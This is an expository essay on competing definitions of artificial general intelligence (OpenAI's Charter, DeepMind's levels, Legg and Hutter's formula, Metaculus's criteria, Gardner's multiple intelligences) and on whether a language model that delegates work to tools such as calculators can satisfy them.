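# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether a system that delegates to tools can meet them

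## What the term covers, and what it is to delegate to a tool

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what should count as intelligence and how broad it has to be, so they also disagree about whether such a machine already exists. In March, Fortune (2026) called the term "stubbornly amorphous", even as it reported that AI companies together worth more than $1 trillion say they are racing toward AGI.

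Much of the argument now concerns systems with more than one part. Most current AI systems have a language model at their core, a network trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers usually connect this model to calculators, search engines, databases and sometimes other models, and it delegates parts of its work to them. When such a system gets a long multiplication right, an observer could credit the model, the calculator or both, and under some definitions of AGI that choice determines whether the system qualifies.

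### Where the term came from

The goal of building artificial general intelligence is much older than the term. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts that the founders of AI in the 1950s wanted machines that think, and that as late as 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. By then the field was turning toward narrower problems, where progress was easier to make and demonstrate.

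The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper written for a 1997 Foresight conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious. He also pictured them with direct access to processors for numerical calculation and databases of facts, which was one reason he thought a machine that only equalled human intelligence would probably surpass human capability. His definition therefore included tools, but as an addition to a machine that could reason without them.

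The phrase did not spread from Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel credits Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Peter Voss, another AI entrepreneur, told Intel in a podcast interview that he, Goertzel and Legg settled on the term together, and in an AI Podcast interview Goertzel was unsure whether Legg or Voss had proposed it. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2005 according to Goertzel and in 2006 according to Pei Wang, another contributor. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

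They wanted the word "general" as a contrast to programs that do one thing. The standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Voss complains that Deep Blue could not even play checkers, and that the intelligence belonged to the engineers who had worked out how to make a computer play chess. Goertzel rejected the name "strong AI" because it implied that Deep Blue was "weak", and because philosophers, following John Searle, already used it for a claim about machines having minds. "General intelligence" also echoed the general factor, or *g*, the statistical factor that reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

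Some researchers objected to the contrast. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was working on trivia, and some of that supposed trivia, including game-playing, later advanced the field. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people, because different problems require different abilities, some of which conflict with each other.

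Definitions of AGI have also narrowed over time. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes how people dropped the physical world from their definitions because robots had trouble with physical objects. By her account, AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a human could do at a computer connected to the internet. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* adds a later narrowing to the economically valuable part of that computer work. A person at a connected computer has a calculator, a search engine and most of the world's reference works, so the standard Mitchell describes compares AGI with a person who has tools.

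### Five families of definition

In their introduction to a later volume on the field's foundations, Wang and Goertzel described intelligence in the AGI sense as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. They left its precise definition as one of the problems for the field to work out. The definitions proposed since then fall roughly into five groups.

- Performance on tasks: a machine qualifies if it does a wide enough range of things as well as people do them, which is the approach of Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI".
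- Economic output: the tasks that count are the ones people get paid for, as in OpenAI's charter.
- Efficiency of learning: what matters is how readily a machine picks up skills that nobody prepared it for, which is what François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, made of coloured grids, are meant to test.
- A profile of human abilities: the machine has to match a person on each of a list of mental abilities, such as memory, reasoning and visual processing, with the list taken from psychology.
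- Understanding: correct answers are not enough unless the machine grasps what they mean.

These overlap in practice. Voss, for instance, defines AGI by the range of jobs a machine could learn, which combines performance and learning. Researchers disagree about the meaning of "general" as well as "intelligence". In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, Wang (2007) distinguishes systems that can solve every problem humans can solve, systems that can solve every computable problem, and systems that can at least try any problem they can represent. He notes that critics of AGI often attack a fourth reading, that the machine can solve any problem at all, and that no AGI researcher has proposed it.

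Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that we should not hope for one of the five definitions to be simply correct, because "intelligence", like "health", both describes something and approves of it. Leaving physical work out of a definition, or counting only paid work, is then a judgement about what is worth doing as well as a technical choice. This seems right about the choice of tasks, but it does less to settle who gets the credit when a calculator does the arithmetic, which is at least partly a question about how the system works.

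### Tasks and abilities

A task is something to be done, while an ability is a property of the doer that explains success on many tasks. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo based his survey of AI testing on this difference, and the cases involving tools depend heavily on it.

Task-oriented evaluation, as Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, sets it out, starts from a set of problems *M* and a system π. For each problem μ the evaluator measures the system's result, *R*(π, μ). Results can vary from one attempt to the next, so the evaluator takes the expected value 𝔼, weights each problem by how much it counts, *p*(μ), and adds up:

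Φ(π, *M*, *p*) = Σ *p*(μ) · 𝔼[*R*(π, μ)], summed over every problem μ in *M*.

Suppose that half of a test is long multiplication and half is reading comprehension, and that a model working alone gets 20% of the products and 60% of the reading questions right. Its score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. If connecting a calculator raises its multiplication score to 100%, its total score doubles to 0.8, although the model reads no better. The formula has no term for how π gets its results. It also doesn't specify what π includes, so someone has to decide before the test begins whether the calculator is part of it.

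Ability-oriented evaluation tries to measure the abilities behind a test score. Hernández-Orallo defines a cognitive ability as a property of an individual that makes it good at a range of tasks involving information. Such an ability is necessary for the tasks it covers but may not be sufficient. Driving well, for example, requires spatial ability but also other abilities. A tester cannot observe an ability directly, and so has to form a concept of it, choose exercises that require it, and infer its presence from the results. This is harder and more error-prone than counting correct answers. Hernández-Orallo's OECD chapter, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, proposed 14 such abilities for describing AI systems, on the view that a machine might have some without the others even where people have them together.

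He also described, well before language models had tools, a delegating machine that almost nobody would call general. His "big-switch" robot uses a good vision system to recognize whether it is facing a chess board or a bridge table, then starts the matching program. With more programs it would play more games, but it cannot play any game its builders left out. Hernández-Orallo makes a related point about planning software, which may plan very well and still be unable to recognize when a problem needs planning. Researchers make that judgement when they put a planning module into a product.

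Unlike the robot, a language model with tools can choose a tool for a request that nobody listed in advance and write the input the tool needs. One side in the AGI dispute regards this as the general ability that matters, while the other thinks the system is still just switching between tools, though with a much better way of choosing them.

### One tool call, step by step

A user might ask a model to multiply 48,271 by 9,364. The software around the model, called the harness, feeds the model its inputs, keeps its memory and runs its tools. Along with the user's question, the harness gives the model a short notice that a calculator is available and that requests for it must take a certain form. The model continues the text by writing a request to the harness, with the calculator's name and the expression to work out. The harness detects the request, pauses the model and runs an ordinary calculator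 program on the expression. The program returns 452,009,644. The harness adds this number to the model's input and restarts the model, which then writes a sentence giving the user the answer.

The calculator did the multiplication. The network treated the question as one for exact arithmetic, chose the calculator over the other options, copied nine digits correctly and reported the result. It can fail at any of these steps. If it writes 48,217 instead of 48,271, the calculator will return 451,503,988, which is correct for the numbers entered but doesn't answer the original question.

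The model could also try the multiplication without a tool. If it has to answer at once, it must produce the leading digits before it has written down any working. On many problems, developers get better results by having the model write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Here it might write that 48,271 × 9,000 is 434,439,000, that 48,271 × 300 is 14,481,300, that 48,271 × 64 is 3,089,344, and that the three add up to 452,009,644. The model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so it can use each line to produce the next, much like working on paper. No other program checks the lines, and an error in one usually makes the total wrong.

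Retrieval works like the calculator but returns text. Suppose someone asks for the revenue in a company's latest annual report. The harness searches a database or the web, either automatically or because the model has written a search request, and places the passages it finds in the model's input. The model then uses them to answer. The network itself has not changed, so the model won't have the retrieved figure in the next conversation unless the passage is supplied again. In the Intel interview, Voss calls language models read-only, with new information held either in an external database or in the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. He regards this as a fundamental obstacle to AGI because he considers learning as one goes the mark of intelligence.

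Yet Voss does not object to tools. He says an AGI would be "a terrific tool user", and if he wanted a poem in a certain style, it could ask ChatGPT to write one without being able to do so itself. He distinguishes a core that must learn and reason on its own from particular skills it may borrow. Gubrud's 1997 account makes the same distinction. Cases are hard when it is unclear whether the borrowed part is a particular skill or part of the core.

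### Where the system ends

What gets credit for the multiplication depends on the system boundary, which determines the parts being judged as one system. There are at least three reasonable places to draw that boundary.

The narrowest boundary includes only the bare model, the trained network with no outside memory, search or code. Within this boundary, a tool call is only a well-formed request for help, so an examiner who wants to know whether the system can multiply has to test the model without a calculator, with or without a chain of thought. A wider boundary adds the harness and the programs it runs. This composite system multiplies without difficulty and is closer to what customers actually use. The widest boundary adds every service the model can reach, including search engines, other companies' models and databases that other people maintain.

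The two wider boundaries give the same result for a calculator that runs inside the harness, but they can give different results when the harness sends the sum to an outside service. On the widest boundary, a system can become more capable because someone else improved a website, and lose that gain when the site goes down. This boundary also counts some people's work as part of the system, which makes the system awkward to compare with a person. The narrowest boundary is awkward too, because few examiners would judge an accountant's competence only by what she can do without paper.

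People arguing over cases like this tend to conflate three questions: whether the system can do the task, whether the ability belongs to the system or to its tools, and whether the system understands what it is doing.

For the multiplication, the task question is easy once someone has fixed the boundary of the system, because anyone can check that the composite system gets the product right. The ability question stays open, because one correct product is weak evidence of how the system would do with other numbers, other problems, other tools or no tools. Understanding is a further question. A pocket calculator gets every product right that fits on its display, but hardly anyone supposes that it knows what a number is. A language model may get the product wrong and still explain correctly why multiplying by ten adds a zero. Anyone who defines AGI by performance alone needs to answer only the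 task question, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose definitions of that kind.

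## Definitions that look only at performance: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Metaculus

OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter, the statement of purpose it published in April 2018, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found the same wording in an archived copy from March 2019, and OpenAI has kept it since. The definition specifies what the systems must accomplish but not how. A single network could qualify, as could a network with a calculator or a thousand programs under one scheduler.

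"Highly autonomous" is the condition most relevant to delegation. It excludes a system that does good work only while a person chooses each step and checks the one before. Using a calculator doesn't make a system less autonomous, because no person has to act. Passing the hard questions to a paid expert would, since part of the work would then be done by the humans it is supposed to outperform, but the Charter sets no limit on such help.

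"Economically valuable work" leaves even more room for tools. Employers pay a bookkeeper for correct accounts, and they don't pay less because the bookkeeper used a spreadsheet. The standard is people with their usual equipment, as with Mitchell's person at a connected computer, so the machine could fairly use equipment too.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced Google DeepMind's levels of AGI in *Position*. They approve of the fact that the Charter does not specify a mechanism, but have doubts about using economic value as the measure. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, although they can contribute to economic value indirectly, as when someone sells a novel or runs a company well. A system might also be able to do valuable work but never do it because the law or public opinion prevents it. People are paid for physical work too, but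 the paper takes OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not mean to include such work.

### The contract with Microsoft

It is harder to leave "most" and "valuable" vague in a contract than in a charter, and for years OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on whether AGI existed. When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" for Microsoft to sell. Willison explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

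In December 2024 The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, citing documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarizes the same report, the contract also kept a version of the Charter's test, with "commercially valuable" in place of "economically valuable". On that account, profit was an additional condition. OpenAI was far from meeting it, since it was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029.

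The two summaries differ on a point that could have mattered in court. In the passage Willison quotes from The Information, the systems must be able to generate the profits, which someone could argue using a forecast. In The Decoder's version, they must actually generate them, which could be confirmed only after the profits were reported. Profit is a poor guide to intelligence because it also depends on prices, competitors and the cost of electricity. Two equally capable systems could fall on opposite sides of the line because one company charged more. Delegation also makes no difference to a profit test except through its cost, because a product's earnings include those from work done by tools and bought-in services.

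Microsoft (2025) announced new terms in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Less now depended on the outcome, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The two companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. The announcement gave no criteria for the panel to apply.

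In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it remained the same. The new terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 removed most of the reason for having either. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI.

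That announcement never mentions AGI. Willison inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports this. The inference looks sound because the announced dates and payments no longer depend on any finding about AGI, though OpenAI did not explicitly say that the clause had ended. The companies appear to have announced no further change by early October 2026. The Charter's sentence on AGI remains, but no panel or profit figure is publicly attached to it.

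### DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI replace the single threshold with a grid. Morris and her co-authors, who include Shane Legg, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. The first is to focus on capabilities rather than processes, so a machine can qualify as AGI without being conscious or thinking or understanding as people do. They follow Alan Turing in asking what machines can do rather than whether they can think, because what machines can do is much easier to measure and matters more for the effects on society. They concede in a footnote that research into the inner workings of networks may one day make process-based measures possible.

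Their other principles specify what to measure. A definition should consider both breadth and skill. The tasks should be cognitive, with physical ones as a bonus, and should be things people value in real life. Showing that a system can do them is enough, even if no one deploys it, which rules out the stricter reading of the $100 billion test and others like it. A definition should also mark stages along the way, not just an endpoint.

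The grid has performance down one side and generality across the top. Generality is either narrow, meaning a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The placements below come from the paper and cover systems that were public in 2023 or earlier.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
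| 0: No AI | no threshold | calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
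| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. An evaluator would compare a system's English prose only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, so "competent" means better than half of them, which is a higher standard than matching the average person. A system earns a general rating at a given level by reaching that level on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple programming, but their overall rating was "emerging" because they were at that level for most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

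A system's level depends on what share of tasks counts as "most". Suppose a system scores at the 95th percentile on 30 tasks out of 100, at the 55th on another 40, and below the median on the rest. It reaches the Competent level on 70 tasks, so it is a Competent AGI if a bare majority suffices, but only an Emerging AGI if the rule is 90 tasks. Morris and colleagues do not specify the share. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. They also leave open which tasks belong on the list and whether some are compulsory. They do not propose a benchmark, but they describe the properties one should have. It should be a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, and a critic could show that a system falls short of a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot.

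According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticized the grid's other axis in 2025 for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of generality for AI agents. Google DeepMind has since taken a more detailed approach too. Its *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) lists human cognitive abilities for AGI to match.

Of the tasks that Morris and colleagues name, the metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, are the most relevant to delegation. They want an AGI benchmark to test whether a system can learn new skills, whether it knows when to ask for help, and whether it can model what other people think and want. To know when to ask for help, a system must estimate how well it would do on its own, both before and after it tries. Morris and colleagues have help from a human in mind, but a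 model makes the same kind of estimate when it decides whether to attempt 48,271 × 9,364 unaided or send it to a calculator. On this view, good delegation is evidence of generality. Hernández-Orallo's big-switch robot would lack that evidence, because it starts the right program for a game but could not recognize when a task was beyond its abilities.

### Calculators and crowds in the grid

*Position* discusses tools, but for the human side of the comparison. Morris and colleagues call it an "open question" whether people should have tools, including AI tools, when an evaluator measures the human standard. They say the answer may depend on the task. For the safety of a self-driving car, the useful comparison is with a driver who has modern assistance systems, because that is who would otherwise be driving. They give no matching rule for the machine's use of tools.

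The grid still gives part of an answer, because it puts calculator software at its lowest level, level 0 ("No AI"). Performance alone can't explain this, since a calculator outperforms every human at arithmetic, and the chess program Stockfish, which outperforms every human at chess, is at level 5. The two programs must be rated differently because of how they work, or because of a convention about which kinds of program count as AI.

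Amazon Mechanical Turk is a more awkward entry. It is an online marketplace where customers pay people around the world to do small tasks. Because people do the work, a customer who saw only the inputs and outputs would find that it handles a very wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as people do. Judged by capabilities, it would do well on the general side of the grid. Morris and colleagues put it at level 0, as "General Non-AI". That is surely right, but reaching that classification requires looking beyond the inputs and outputs to who does the work.

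So the grid takes some account of process, since it excludes performance borrowed from people but not from other sources. It classes a calculator as no AI, and the paper has no rule on whether the result counts towards a language model's rating when the model sends its arithmetic to one. The natural reading is that it does, because the rating applies to a system and the definition doesn't require a system to be a single network. But under the same reading, a chatbot that passed every task to Mechanical Turk would count as an AGI, even though the grid puts Mechanical Turk itself at level 0.

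### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg had already attempted a stricter definition, with Marcus Hutter, one that does without human beings as a standard. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychology and distilled them into a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into mathematics:

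Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*.

It is a weighted sum of results, like the formula for a test score in Hernández-Orallo's survey, but the list of problems is infinite and the examiner doesn't choose the weights.

- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess can be an environment, and so can guessing how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. The rewards define the goal.
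- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment over all time. Legg and Hutter consider only environments that never pay out more than 1 altogether, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- *E* is the set of all environments of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.
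- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting score, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence tests already depend on it. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should continue with 10, even though a more complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

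Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure. It wins at chess, but chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in all the others. A crude learner that only tallies which actions have led to reward in the past would score higher, because it picks up simple regularities in almost every environment. The measure therefore quantifies what the founders of the AGI field meant by "general".

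Nobody can calculate the number, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from it "is not straightforward". Others object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the formula. If simple environments are not more likely or more important than complex ones, the ranking of agents could change.

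Legg and Hutter also describe the roles of agent and environment without saying where to draw the line between them, which matters when a system delegates to tools. They put no limits on the agent's internal workings, and they remark that the agent, π, could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Someone therefore has to decide whether a tool belongs to the agent or the environment before calculating the sum.

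Suppose a language model gets a fifth of all long multiplications right. One environment is a quiz that sets multiplications and gives reward in proportion to the number of correct answers, up to a total of 1. Another environment, the equipped quiz, is identical except that it also returns the product of any two numbers the agent sends it.

If the calculator is part of the agent, the composite system earns 1 in both the plain quiz and the equipped quiz. Because it always has the calculator, it also gains in every other environment where exact arithmetic brings reward, such as keeping a shop's books or steering a spacecraft.

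If the calculator belongs to the environment, the agent is the bare model. It earns 0.2 in the plain quiz and can earn 1 in the equipped quiz if it learns to send the right requests. Among other environments, it benefits only in those that contain a calculator. Giving the model a calculator then means moving it from one environment to another, which doesn't change its intelligence because Υ already sums over both.

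In an invented example, the plain quiz takes 100 bits to describe and the equipped quiz takes 110, so the equipped quiz has 1/1,024 of the plain quiz's weight. If the plain quiz's weight is counted as one unit, the two environments together contribute 1 + 1/1,024, or about 1.001, when the calculator is inside the agent, and 0.2 + 1/1,024, or about 0.201, when it is outside. The same machinery therefore scores about five times higher on these two environments when the calculator is described as part of the agent.

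The extra ten bits may be an overestimate, because a quiz that marks multiplications already has to compute the products and might need only a little more code to provide them. But even giving both quizzes equal weight would only narrow the gap, with totals of 2 and 1.2.

The formula doesn't favour either description. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to have any internal structure, but that doesn't determine where the agent ends and its environment begins. An animal's skin is an obvious boundary, but a language model whose harness can call a program on the same computer, a search engine in another country or a paid worker has no obvious boundary, so the person who computes Υ would have to choose one.

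### Metaculus's requirement of unity

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn a record for accuracy, had to write a definition that would let it settle a question with a yes or a no. Its two best-known questions on AGI are mostly lists of tests. To satisfy the one about "weakly general AI", a system has to do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind set for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
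- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that a reader can resolve only with common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

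The question about the first "general AI" system is harder. It requires the following:

- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try their best to expose the machine;
- robotic skill enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable hardware;
- at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a large set of exam questions from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues;
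- correct first attempts on 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises.

Up to this point both questions define AGI only by performance on a short list of tasks, but they then add a requirement about how the system is built. A single unified system has to meet all the conditions, and a set of sub-systems cobbled together, each specialised for one of the tests, does not count. As a sign of unity, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and name the objects it sees while it plays the game or builds the car. This is meant as a safeguard against assembly from parts, not as an extra test of introspection.

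The big-switch robot fails. A language model with a calculator probably passes, because it reads the SAT question, decides what to work out, calls the calculator and can explain each step, and because a calculator is useful for many problems outside the exam. From 2016, the SAT also let human candidates use a calculator on one of its two mathematics portions. A strict judge might therefore take the tool away for the other portion, which had about a third of the mathematics questions.

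The *Montezuma's Revenge* task is less clear. Suppose a language model hands the controls to a separate network, trained only on that game, and comments on the play while watching the screen. The model can report progress and name the objects, so the system shows the sign of unity, but the network that plays is exactly the sort of specialist the clause is meant to exclude. I expect the clause's purpose to take priority over the sign. The model car raises a milder version of the problem. It seems acceptable for a language model to direct a general-purpose controller for robot arms, but not one built for a single model kit. Whether a system satisfies the clause thus depends on how specialised its parts are and whether the whole can do things outside the list. Both are matters of degree that the people who settle the question will have to judge.

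As of July 26, 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus's list of AGI questions were August 23, 2028 for weakly general AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. The second question's robot requirement, which the DeepMind grid would not impose, presumably explains part of the four-year gap. The gap is little evidence of the unity clause's effect, because both questions contain that clause.

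### Whose performance it is

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines how far a verdict on AGI can depend on the choice of definition. It applies six positions on what AGI is to a claim that has circulated in several forms, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance could confirm the claim, and only if the chosen tasks were accepted as broad enough. The economic definition gave no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing labour on a large scale. On DeepMind's levels, the systems counted as "Emerging". Definitions based on a profile of human abilities or on efficient learning did not confirm the claim either, and the sixth position rules out yes-or-no answers.

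Aguilera Briones sorts definitions by what they count as an achievement, which separates OpenAI's Charter and DeepMind's grid from the plain performance view under which the claim was certified. That looser view, common in public argument, sets no list of tasks in advance and lets the person making the claim choose them afterwards. On five criteria for a usable public standard, it earned one "partial" and four "low" ratings. The Charter earned "partial" on all five, and leaves occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time unspecified. DeepMind's levels did better, with "high" ratings for generality and for clarity about autonomy.

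The article discloses that one person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and assigned the scores, and that no one else has yet repeated the exercise. The claim being tested is a reconstruction, not a quotation. The evidence comes from 2024 and 2025 sources, so the verdicts do not carry over to the systems of late 2026. The comparison is more useful for showing which definitions can give different verdicts than for judging any machine.

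There are still good reasons to ignore process. Anyone can check whether the accounts balance or the program runs, but researchers have no agreed way to detect understanding or consciousness. Definitions tied to a mechanism also become outdated. Gubrud's original definition required systems that rival the brain in complexity, and Morris and colleagues point out that today's networks succeed without learning as people do. Finally, most reasons to care whether AGI exists concern its effects. A translator who loses her clients to a machine is no better off if the machine is several programs rather than one. In Aguilera Briones's sharper version of the argument, if a system produces expert work across a wide range of paid cognitive tasks, demanding something more can look like letting metaphysics obscure a plain fact.

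The main objection is that a performance score does not show who or what deserves credit for the performance. Mechanical Turk performs well because its workers do. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table written in advance, and the credit seems to belong to the people who wrote the table. A language model with a calculator is a much less extreme case, but the three cannot be distinguished by score alone. The definitions in this section rely on something other than the score to separate them. The DeepMind grid has a row for things that are not AI, Metaculus has a clause about unity, and Legg and Hutter leave the distinction to whoever decides what counts as part of the agent.

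A defender of performance definitions can accept most of this and reply that evaluators need only state which parts belong to the system, exclude human helpers, and rate the whole. That works for a buyer who will always use the system with the same parts. The rating is less useful as a forecast, because it holds only while those parts stay in place. Two systems with equal scores may perform very differently if a calculator goes offline or a task arises for which no tool exists. To predict which will still perform well, an evaluator needs to know what the central model can do by itself.

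## Gardner's multiple intelligences as a standard for machines

A central model's own ability may not be a single quantity. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether people have one general intelligence or several separate ones. The answer matters for machines made of parts, because if a human mind is already a collection of specialized parts, then a language model with a calculator, an image generator and a robot arm is not so different in kind. Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, made the best-known case for several intelligences in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind*.

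### Eight intelligences

The idea grew partly out of Gardner's work with brain-damaged patients at a veterans' hospital in Boston. Gardner (2025) recalls in *Multiple Intelligences* that an injury could take away one capacity, such as language, reading, music or face recognition. He concluded that the mind is best thought of as a set of partly independent computers, some of which work better than others in any one person.

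Gardner and Moran (2006), in *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory*, define an intelligence as a biological and psychological potential to process information. A culture can activate this potential, and people use it to solve problems or make things that the culture values. Davis, Christodoulou and Seider (2011), in *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter they wrote with Gardner, list eight criteria for deciding whether a candidate qualifies:

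- Some people, such as prodigies, savants or stroke patients, have much more or much less of it than of their other abilities.
- It has its own structures in the brain.
- It develops along its own path as a child grows up.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history, with forerunners in other species.
- People can express its content in symbols, such as writing or musical notation.
- Mental tests offer some support for it.
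- Laboratory tasks can separate it from other intelligences.
- It has a core set of mental processes for handling its own kind of information.

Gardner began with seven intelligences and added the naturalist one in the mid-1990s. He has also considered an "existential" intelligence for questions about life and death, but does not think it meets the criteria well enough.

| Intelligence | What it covers | Example |
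|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | analysing and producing spoken and written language | a playwright or a lawyer |
| Logical-mathematical | equations, proofs, calculations and abstract problems | a mathematician proving a theorem |
| Spatial | recognising and manipulating images of space, large or small | an architect or a sculptor |
| Musical | producing, remembering and making sense of patterns of sound | a composer |
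| Bodily-kinesthetic | using one's own body to make things or solve problems | a ballet dancer or an orthopaedic surgeon |
| Naturalist | telling apart kinds of plants, animals and weather | a botanist or a meteorologist |
| Interpersonal | other people's moods, desires, motives and intentions | a therapist |
| Intrapersonal | one's own moods, desires, motives and intentions | someone who knows which job would make her miserable |

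In Gardner's theory, everyone except people with severe brain damage has all eight intelligences, in different proportions. Each intelligence handles a particular kind of content, which is why Gardner doesn't count attention or motivation. An intelligence is also different from a sense. A blind person can have excellent spatial intelligence, and people can use language equally well through hearing, sight or touch.

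Gardner's criteria are meant for identifying human faculties, and some of them don't apply to a machine, which has no evolutionary history or childhood. Using his theory as a standard for AGI therefore requires keeping his list of eight intelligences but dropping most of the criteria.

### The general factor

The main rival theory goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, who argued in 1904 for a single general intelligence. It rests on the fact that scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, which psychologists call the positive manifold. Gardner accepts this pattern. *Are There Multiple Intelligences in the Human Mind* quotes Gardner as saying that almost every test of ability correlates at least a little with the others. The psychologist Russell Warne wrote this critical chapter, which appears on the website of RIOT IQ, a company that sells an IQ test.

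A correlation, *r*, is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step. In the simplest model with a general factor, *g*, each test has a loading, λ, which is its correlation with *g*. Any two tests *i* and *j* are then correlated only because both depend on *g*:

*r*(*i*, *j*) = λ(*i*) · λ(*j*)

Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and the mental rotation of shapes 0.6. The model predicts correlations of 0.56 between vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 between vocabulary and rotation, and 0.42 between arithmetic and rotation. Factor analysis works in reverse, finding the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores that *g* accounts for. In this example, *g* accounts for 64% of the differences in vocabulary but only 36% in rotation, so a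 strong general factor still leaves room for separate abilities.

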